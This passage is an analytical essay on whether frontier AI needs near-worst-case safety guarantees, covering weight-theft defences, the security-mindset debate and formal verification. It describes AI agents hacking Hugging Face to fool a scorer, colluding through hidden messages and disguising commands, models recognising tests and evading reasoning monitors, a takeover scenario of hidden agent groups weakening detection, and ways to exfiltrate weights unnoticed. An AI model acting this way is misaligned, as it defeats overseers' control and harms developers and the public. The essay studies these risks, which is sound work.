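| What a thief gains | messages sent under that key | the model itself |

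Of the differences between model weights and cryptographic keys, only size helps the defender. A spy can write a 128-bit key on a scrap of paper, but a terabyte of weights is more than 60 billion times as large.

A company that sells access to a model must keep its weights loaded, whereas the custodian of a key can lock it up between uses. Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Staff may also keep extra copies. *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres, mentions that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

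A company cannot limit the damage from stolen weights by training a new model every month, because the stolen model will still work.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

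| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | amateur attempts | multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | opportunistic attempts by professionals | weights only on servers, never on personal devices |
| 3 | crime syndicates and insiders | approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | hardware limits on the output rate, four independent layers |
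| 5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The fifth level also requires formal verification of key hardware, supervision of everyone who enters, and protection equivalent to what some of the government's most sensitive secrets receive. Security takes priority over keeping the model available, so staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

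Even so, the fifth level is weaker than a near-worst-case guarantee. It requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop *most* top-priority operations, and RAND attaches no probability to that claim. Some of the experts thought the third level would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The eight layers, like the strong links in a warhead, also need to be independent of one another. An attacker could defeat all eight at once by recruiting an administrator able to switch them off.

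RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

### A draft standard for the fifth level

Nevo, who had led the RAND report, followed it with *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach that level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

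Under their design, a company would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code could run. At least two authorized people would have to be present in the secure areas, and sensitive operations on the weights would need two people's approval. Data sent between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, for the same reason that cross-domain guards use filters with different code. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave each enclave.

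The draft leaves some difficult questions open. It doesn't set the bandwidth limit. It relies on private companies to vet their staff, although the companies may lack the powers needed to find a spy. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this would provide meaningful assurance.

Current chips don't meet the requirements either. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. New chips and buildings take years to develop, so the task force wants companies to start now. It wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach the fifth level within six months of deciding to. Some prototyping is already under way, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

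### What the companies say they do

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, as did a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but this doesn't commit the companies to following it.

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage holding its research weights, and that its research network could send data only to specified internet destinations. It had also called for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they were loaded. Later, before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It responded in part by testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily.

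Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorize access to its model weights. It had also begun to limit outbound bandwidth from the systems that held them, but did not publish the limit. These measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels based on RAND's. The strictest recommendations applied to models that could automate AI research. The framework described the level of protection to aim for but gave less detail about particular controls.

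These statements show that the companies have adopted or endorsed some of the right ideas, but they provide weak assurance. They don't specify how low the bandwidth limits are, how many people could approve each other's requests, or how often anyone grants an exception. None describes keeping all frontier weights on hardware with no internet connection, which would be hard to reconcile with selling access online.

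### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

The bandwidth limit comes closer than any other part of the design to a near-worst-case guarantee. As with a covert channel, the time needed to copy a file is its size in bits (8 trillion for a terabyte) divided by the transfer rate.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
| --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
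| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

If hardware enforces the limit, these times hold even when an undetected attacker controls all the software inside the enclave. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights are already public, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, a secret model of that size would take 259 days to copy at one megabit per second. But the thief may not need every bit. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would halve the time, though it would make the model somewhat worse.

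The limit also has to apply to the combined output of all the copies. If ten enclaves hold the same terabyte of weights and each may send one megabit per second, a thief can take a different tenth from each and have the full set in about nine days.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides could be right about different uses of a model. AI models produce text in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word, and an uncompressed token takes roughly 32 bits. A limit of one megabit per second would therefore allow about 600 users to receive 50 tokens per second each, which might suit a research laboratory. A service with a million such users at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief could copy a terabyte in 83 minutes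 using all of that capacity, or in about six days using only 1% of it to avoid detection.

Thiergart and colleagues have the research laboratory in mind, where they expect the most valuable models to work mainly on the company's own research. They suggest removing the models' long working notes before sending answers out of the enclave. They acknowledge that the method fails if the legitimate output is not much smaller than the weights.

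Larger transfers would have to use encrypted physical media. A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the guarantee still depends partly on the people who handle the drives and the decryption keys.

### A much cheaper attacker

RAND's levels classify attackers partly by their skill, and AI is making that skill easier to obtain. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

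By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The designers of this new network had deliberately left no way in and had strengthened it using a threat model and a security review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

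In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. These results imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78% on that network under those conditions.

The conditions favoured the attacker. No security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. The models also still have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

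The missing safeguards make the result less relevant to ordinary customers but more relevant to theft. A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's external controls and try to train away its refusals. A stolen copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore help whoever has it steal other things, including the next model.

AI models that make skilled attacks cheap weaken defences that depend on attackers not finding a software flaw. They do much less to weaken a hardware limit on bandwidth, which is designed to hold even if an attacker has already taken over the software. Defenders can also use these models to search for flaws, and a developer has access to its own model before anyone else does.

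### Slower research

Strict protection would slow the research and training that make the weights valuable. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, and a company might not be able to spread one training run across several sites. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, but others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical.

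If these rules slowed research by 10%, a company would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. That is 40% of a three-month lead, and a competitor with looser security would not lose as much time.

The task force proposes preparing the buildings and hardware now but adopting the strictest rules only when a model needs them. That would postpone much of the burden. But the company itself would still have to decide to tighten security, which would slow its own work, perhaps just as its model became most valuable. A six-month changeover could also be too slow. Only eight months separated the AI Security Institute's two results, a partial success on a weak network and a perfect record on its hardest one.

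### The short lead over open-weight models

The theft of a model's weights matters less if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far each leading open-weight model lagged by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

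Other measurements give similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to the public tests, in which case the public scores understate the gap.

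Like a cryptographic key, a model's weights may need strong protection only for a limited time. Once an equally capable model is free to download, keeping the weights secret still protects the company's investment but does little for public safety. This weakens the case for spending heavily to protect a model that the public already uses, especially if the protection takes years to build.

The argument is less convincing for a model that a company has not released. Raschka's measure leaves out private models, and he points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with them. A few months can also be valuable, because keeping the weights secret gives organisations more time to reassess their resilience before every attacker has an equally capable model. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the December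 test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to do this now.

### What secure weights leave unprotected

Rivals can narrow the gap without stealing the weights. They can train a model to imitate another model's answers, a method called distillation, or learn how the developer built it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can sometimes reveal it. Guaranteeing that no copy of the weights leaves is therefore much narrower than guaranteeing that nobody else gains the capability.

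Securing a model's weights also doesn't ensure that the model behaves safely. A model in a perfectly isolated building could still give a legitimate user dangerous instructions or sabotage the research it was meant to do. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider that might try to copy itself out, and many of the defences against spies would also hinder such a model. But their draft contains no measures designed specifically for that threat, which became harder to dismiss when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

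## Whether frontier AI creates the same need

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI itself was running them, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented the attack. Such behaviour calls for a near-worst-case guarantee if it has the features that led people to demand one elsewhere: a very large loss, little chance of recovery, a capable opponent or an unforeseeable accident, and failures that may go unnoticed.

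The size of the possible loss is the least disputed of these features. Yudkowsky has argued that AI is nearly certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who wrote a long rebuttal of that view in 2023, still put the chance of "doom" at around 5%. That is 50,000 times the American limit for a warhead in an accident. The comparison is loose, because the limit applies to one weapon in one accident and Pope's estimate covers the whole future of AI. AI companies are more optimistic but have become less so. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The main disagreement is about the other features, especially whether there is an opponent.

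### An optimizer as an attacker

Yudkowsky bases his case on the security mindset, a term the computer-security expert Bruce Schneier uses for the habit of asking how a system might fail. In his dialogue for MIRI, Yudkowsky divides it into two skills. The easier one, "ordinary paranoia", is to imagine attacks and block each one. The harder one is to find the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesign the system to rely on fewer of them.

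Yudkowsky's example from AI is a system that might make a breakthrough while running overnight. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to gain power that fast, he answered that nobody should have to guess the speed. He said the system should measure its own improvement and pause at a set limit until a programmer approves, so that it is safe even if the improvement takes a millisecond. This has the form of a near-worst-case guarantee because it is meant to hold at any speed of improvement.

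*AI safety mindset*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains that security is harder than most engineering, such as building a bridge, because a design has to survive every attack an opponent can think of. The article accepts that an AI is not an adversary if everything goes right. But it argues that a capable AI searches through possible actions for whatever scores best, and that this search puts much the same strain on a design as an attacker would.

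Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical AI that maximizes a numerical reward signal. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train AIXI to do what they wanted. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. AIXI could do this without malfunctioning or hating anyone, because its designers would have overlooked an action that earned more reward than the one they had in mind.

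AIXI is a mathematical idealization that nobody can build, so it shows what a perfect maximizer would do, but not whether training produces anything like one. Pope thinks training almost never does. In his view, a language model predicts text without wanting to predict text, just as water runs downhill but doesn't dig a lake deeper to fall further.

### Training without an opponent

Pope's main objection to the security mindset is that nobody is trying to defeat the training process. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer network will soon block almost none, because attackers learn which ones get through. A training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time would not become less effective with use, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, does not adapt to get around it. Pope therefore considers such a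 method very close to a full solution.

Pope also thinks that perfect robustness is the wrong goal. He joked about a parenting book that applied the security mindset to children and promised proof that they would have exactly the intended goals. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person behave badly, but we don't conclude from this that everyone has bad values. In his view, what matters is whether a person or an AI steers towards such situations or away from them.

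If Pope is right that the odds stay put, developers can learn from experience in a way that the Navy could not learn from its key inventories. That removes one reason for a stricter standard. It does not make 1% a small number. If a company trains 50 models, and each has an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

Many bad models would do little harm, and developers would catch some of them in testing. But to know that the method works 99% of the time, someone has to tell the good models from the bad ones, and a bad model might behave well while people are watching.

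Pope conceded much of this last point. He wrote that a sufficiently bad alignment failure would make the AI an adversary, and he later agreed that the security mindset would be appropriate for anyone facing one. He also accepted that users attack models with cleverly written prompts. But he argues that an adversary that does not yet exist cannot interfere with today's research, and that the research should aim to keep it from existing.

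Yudkowsky has the same aim. In his dialogue, he advises developers never to run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, instead of relying on barriers to make it fail. Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about how hard this is. One reply to Pope was that gradient descent may be neutral, but developers choose what it rewards and which data it learns from. If most choices lead to a hostile AI, developers need the security mindset before training starts. Pope thinks acceptable choices are much easier to find, partly because training data contains so many examples of people acting on human values.

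### Which mind to plan for

A 2022 forum post, *Extreme Security*, makes the related complaint that when someone proposes a safeguard, critics imagine an AI with exactly the abilities and motives needed to defeat it. The post compares this to planning for a supervillain who designed the AI to pass every check. Real defenders often plan for the opponents they are likely to meet. "Password" is a bad password because attackers try it, and it would be an excellent one if, for some psychological reason, they never thought of it. Developers should likewise ask what kind of mind their training is likely to produce.

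The post acknowledges that such arguments are fragile because they depend on how people will build advanced AI. It describes models scaled up from text prediction as less worrying than models built through complicated, layered reinforcement learning, in which many possible agents could influence their own or one another's training. Developers have since moved some way towards the second kind. OpenAI now uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, although that doesn't mean agents influence their training in the way the post describes.

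A commenter replied that safety checks act as a filter, and that what comes through depends on how rare good models are. Let a be the share of candidate models that are aligned, and f the share of misaligned ones that pass every check. If all the aligned models pass, the share of passing models that are aligned is

a / (a + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose the checks catch 999 of every 1,000 misaligned models, so f is 0.001. If one candidate in 100 is aligned, about 91% of the models that pass are aligned. If only one in 10,000 is aligned, the same checks give about 9%. Nobody knows a, the share of candidates that are aligned, for frontier models, so the post's view of the danger and its critic's could both be consistent with the formula even if they differ completely.

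In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris separates several arguments that look alike because they all assume the worst. One applies when there is an opponent. If ten clever people review a misaligned AI's plans, the AI will probably find a harmful plan whose flaw they miss, however rare such plans are, so removing some of its options achieves little. Another applies when there is no opponent but most possible outcomes are bad. Gradient descent "isn't trying to kill you", in his words, so if half the models it might find are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is 50%. The risk then depends on how common dangerous models are, so showing that one exists proves little.

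Researchers also assume the worst as a method, as the inventors of public-key encryption did. *My research methodology* looks for training methods where nobody can tell a plausible story in which the AI ends up deceiving its developers and resisting correction. It sets this target in the hope of finding a solution that works however the facts turn out. One researcher, commenting on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, warned that such assumptions usually make a problem significantly harder, so people should be careful where they make them.

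These distinctions affect what to require of AI companies. Assuming the worst case in order to organize research gives no reason to forbid the release of a model that falls short of that standard, but an actual opponent does, because it makes ordinary evidence of safety much less useful. A large number of possible accidents would also be a reason, even if each were unlikely. Shlegeris mentions that there may be 100 scenarios about as plausible as a terrorist joining the team that labels training data. If each had an independent chance of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one happening would be about 10%.

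### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

Pope and the others had to argue mostly from theory at the time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a real case. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

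OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

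The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not actually using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

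This is close to what Yudkowsky and Arbital would predict. The agents searched persistently for weaknesses without an attacker directing them, and they found some that OpenAI had missed. They also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the records, an agent seemed to run one command while actually running another. The cases found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

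The agents worked against the scorer, and any security system in their way, more than against people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of wanting to deceive humans. They also found no plan that went beyond the test. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this seldom changed what they did. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

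The test conditions were unusual, since OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards and impossible tasks push an agent towards cheating. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour. Pope could answer that OpenAI had probably rewarded something it should not have, and that the remedy is better training. The incident therefore shows that a model can act as an opponent without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how often training produces such models, or that any of them has lasting goals of its own.

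### Tests that a model can recognize

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to support Pope's view that better training fixes such problems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new test built from the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a tempting target planted outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in training but had not trained the model on imitations of this test.

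However, GPT-6 Astra may have known it was being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, argues that the situation was contrived and that at least half the time the model reasoned about how it would be graded. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. The model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

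The problem had been growing for at least a year. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when people were testing it. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being evaluated.

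The more tests a model recognizes, the more this weakens the evidence. If a model passes 30,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in 10,000 by the 3/n rule. If it recognized half the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only 15,000 count as evidence, and the bound rises modestly, to one in 5,000. But if it recognized 99% of them, only 300 count, and the bound rises to one in 100.

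Developers can count recognition only when a model states it. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did, so the true rate may be higher than the measured one. OpenAI also found that when researchers told the model to try to evade monitoring of its reasoning, it sometimes could. A failure could therefore go unseen both in testing and in use.

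A model can recognize a test without behaving worse outside it. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was about as large when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned being evaluated. Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its task, but it often suspected that they were fake. The institute did not know whether it would have attacked real ones. Nobody has caught a frontier model behaving well in tests to pursue a hidden plan later, but the tests are now poorly suited to detecting this.

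### Whether people could recover

People have contained every known AI failure so far, which they could not do with a nuclear explosion. After the July incident, OpenAI encrypted its most capable models, isolated them more strictly and extended its monitoring to all their tool use. The monitoring system can page a human, who can stop the model. If people keep containing failures, developers will learn something from each one before the next, as in ordinary engineering.

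The details of the incident are less reassuring. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had already gained administrator access to the shared software store in June and were leaving messages there. OpenAI investigated after the store broke down on July 4. It paused some tests, installed a fresh copy of the store two days later and then restarted the experiments. By July 8 agents were exchanging messages again. The attack on Hugging Face weakened sharply on July 12, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

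*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives a personal view of what more capable agents might do. They could keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, then draw newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the development of future AI. If governments and armies depended on that AI by then, the group might be able to seize power. In August, Cotra expected that frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She fears that July may have been the last clear warning, because the agents involved then were hardly trying to hide from people.

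Each step is speculative, and people would have chances to interrupt the process. But if a sceptic gave each of the five steps only a one in ten chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000, which is still ten times the limit for a warhead in an accident.

*Security Mindset*, a forum post by a security professional with more than 20 years' experience, argues that software developers learned to fix common flaws only after seeing many examples. The author thought AI developers would probably not get several real examples of each kind of failure, because the first serious one might kill everyone. Developers have since seen many real cases of cheating, and some of deception, without a catastrophe, which partly contradicts this prediction. But they have not seen a capable model try to stay hidden for months, and it is unclear how much they can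 learn about that from the milder failures.

The argument for recovery therefore depends heavily on detection. OpenAI can stop its agents when it knows something is wrong, just as the Navy could have changed its procedures if it had known about Walker.

### Copies that fail together

A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and their shared weights are a common cause of failure. If one copy checks another's work and both have the same blind spots, the checker is likely to miss the errors those blind spots cause.

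In the July attack, 700 agents that were supposed to be separate did not act as independent safeguards. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and more than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. Shared weights were only part of the reason, because the agents also persuaded one another. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, in order to benefit the group. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some circumstances, which might explain this.

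Using a different model may not be enough. The other 5% or so of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, and they also joined in. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records because there were too many for people to read in the time available. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

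Copies of a model don't always act alike, because each has read different things and a model's behavior is partly random. One agent refused to take part in the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account, and the agent that had proposed it dropped it. But a company could not count on one of its copies objecting, since ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents in July.

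Identical copies also have an advantage over human staff. Developers can learn something about every copy by studying one carefully, as with the seL4 kernel, and a company can retrain the model once and replace every copy. But any flaw that remains after retraining will be in every copy, including the ones that check the others' work.

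## Whether a guarantee of that kind can be stated and shown for an AI model

Frontier AI has some of the features that made a guarantee possible elsewhere. The companies that build it are rich, and a proof about one copy of a model would cover every copy, as with seL4. But nobody can state exactly what a model must never do, the part that needs checking is enormous, and customers want a model that can do almost anything.

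The one-point rule for warheads limits nuclear yield, a physical quantity, to the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a comparable rule for a chatbot, that it must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, since a dose that cures one patient may kill another. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

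Kimi K3 has about 320 million weights for each of the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Size would matter less if engineers could divide the model into parts with known jobs. To assess a power grid, they look up how often each transformer and circuit breaker fails and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains that this doesn't work for neural networks, because nobody can easily break them into such components. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that developers also have no blueprint of a model's internal logic, because they don't write its weights but fit them to data in training.

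Restricting a model to a few well-defined tasks would make a guarantee easier to state and show, but much of a general-purpose model's value comes from requests that nobody foresaw.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues think developers could give powerful AI systems quantitative guarantees without anyone having to understand the weights. In their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", developers build a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both.

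Suppose an AI plans the output of a country's power stations. The world model would contain equations for the flow of electricity and a range of possible weather and demand. The specification might require the chance of overloading any line to stay below a fixed limit. The verifier would examine each plan and produce a proof that others could check. The grid operator would use only plans that passed.

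This would be a near-worst-case guarantee, with the world model as its main assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in that assumption add up. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that passes the check is safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this allows up to a 1% chance of failure over 10,000 steps, which is 10,000 times the limit for a warhead in an accident.

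Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models outside narrow engineering problems. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data on the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

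Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also point out that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Finally, they argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible.

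That last argument seems the weakest. A dangerous AI needs only one plan that usually works, whereas a verifier has to show that a plan does no harm under every condition the world model allows. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form people can't inspect.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things each person might do and requiring a plan to be safe for all of them. But if the list includes everything people are capable of, hardly any plan will pass, since almost any email could prompt some reader to do something terrible. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, asked how anyone could specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could do if it were limited to tasks that people could formally verify.

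Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024. It originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". By May 2026, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency considered a timely international consensus less likely. It had also cancelled the programme's machine-learning track and moved its £18 million to verification tools, because frontier AI had improved faster than expected. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), a programme leader recalled thinking that the agency would probably not have selected any of the track's applicants.

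The programme now aims to help AI agents produce verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. Verifying such systems is much closer to the seL4 proof than to a guarantee about everything a frontier model does.

### What tools can prove about a neural network

Other researchers try to prove facts about the network itself. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It repeats this over many layers. Researchers use verification tools to try to prove that the output stays within a certain range for every input in a given range. For an image classifier, they might prove that changing each pixel's brightness by less than 1% can never change the label "stop sign" to another label.

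Such a guarantee is hard to prove because the number of cases doubles with each unit that could be either zero or positive. Fifty such units give 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Tools avoid checking every case by calculating upper and lower bounds, but the bounds can be loose. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a tool that bounds the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Over many layers, the bounds can become too loose to prove anything.

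Researchers have proved useful properties of experimental networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, which have about 13,000 weights each. VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, has included the image classifier VGG16, which has about 138 million weights, but the properties to prove about it concern small changes to particular photographs. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many weights as VGG16. Even a proof that its answer stays the same when someone changes one word would not show that the answer is safe.

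*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. A year later, Ammann wrote that even a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable might be out of reach. Ammann sees more promise in certificates. One example is a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. AI can do the hard work of finding the certificate, and a small program can check it. This approach suits machines whose behavior follows known equations, but nobody has a comparable quantity for a conversation.

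### Ceilings from aviation and nuclear power

If nobody can prove that a model is safe, developers might still keep the probability of disaster below a fixed limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) and MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* describe such limits used in other fields.

| Event | Limit | Counted per |
| --- | --- | --- |
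| Failure that prevents an American aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely | 1 in 10⁹ | flight-hour |
| Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant: unacceptable above | 1 in 10⁴ | plant-year |
| The same: broadly acceptable below | 1 in 10⁶ | plant-year |
| Death of the crew on a NASA mission | 1 in 270 | mission |

Anyone who applies such a limit to an AI model has to choose a unit, as Carl Walske did for warheads. Even a limit of one failure per billion requests could allow a failure every day in a service that handled a billion requests a day.

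Koessler and colleagues want companies and eventually regulators to define limits of this kind, for example on how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. But they advise against basing decisions on the limits alone. Analysts would trace the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and specify safeguards for models that reach that level. The company would then mainly test for the ability, which is easier to measure than the risk.

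They recommend this indirect approach because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as the makers of early nuclear weapons had. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the most serious risks, such as losing control of an AI, have no relevant historical data.

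Wisakanto and colleagues propose estimating likelihood and severity only to within broad bands, such as a factor of ten. This is more honest than giving a precise figure, but it may not show whether a risk is below a set limit. If assessors put the yearly chance of a disaster between one in 100 and one in 100,000, they can't tell whether it is below a limit of one in 10,000.

A safety margin is the usual remedy. A company that thinks its estimate might be ten times too low would release a model only if the estimate was no more than a tenth of the limit. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such margins, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave them out.

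### What 10,000 clean runs would show

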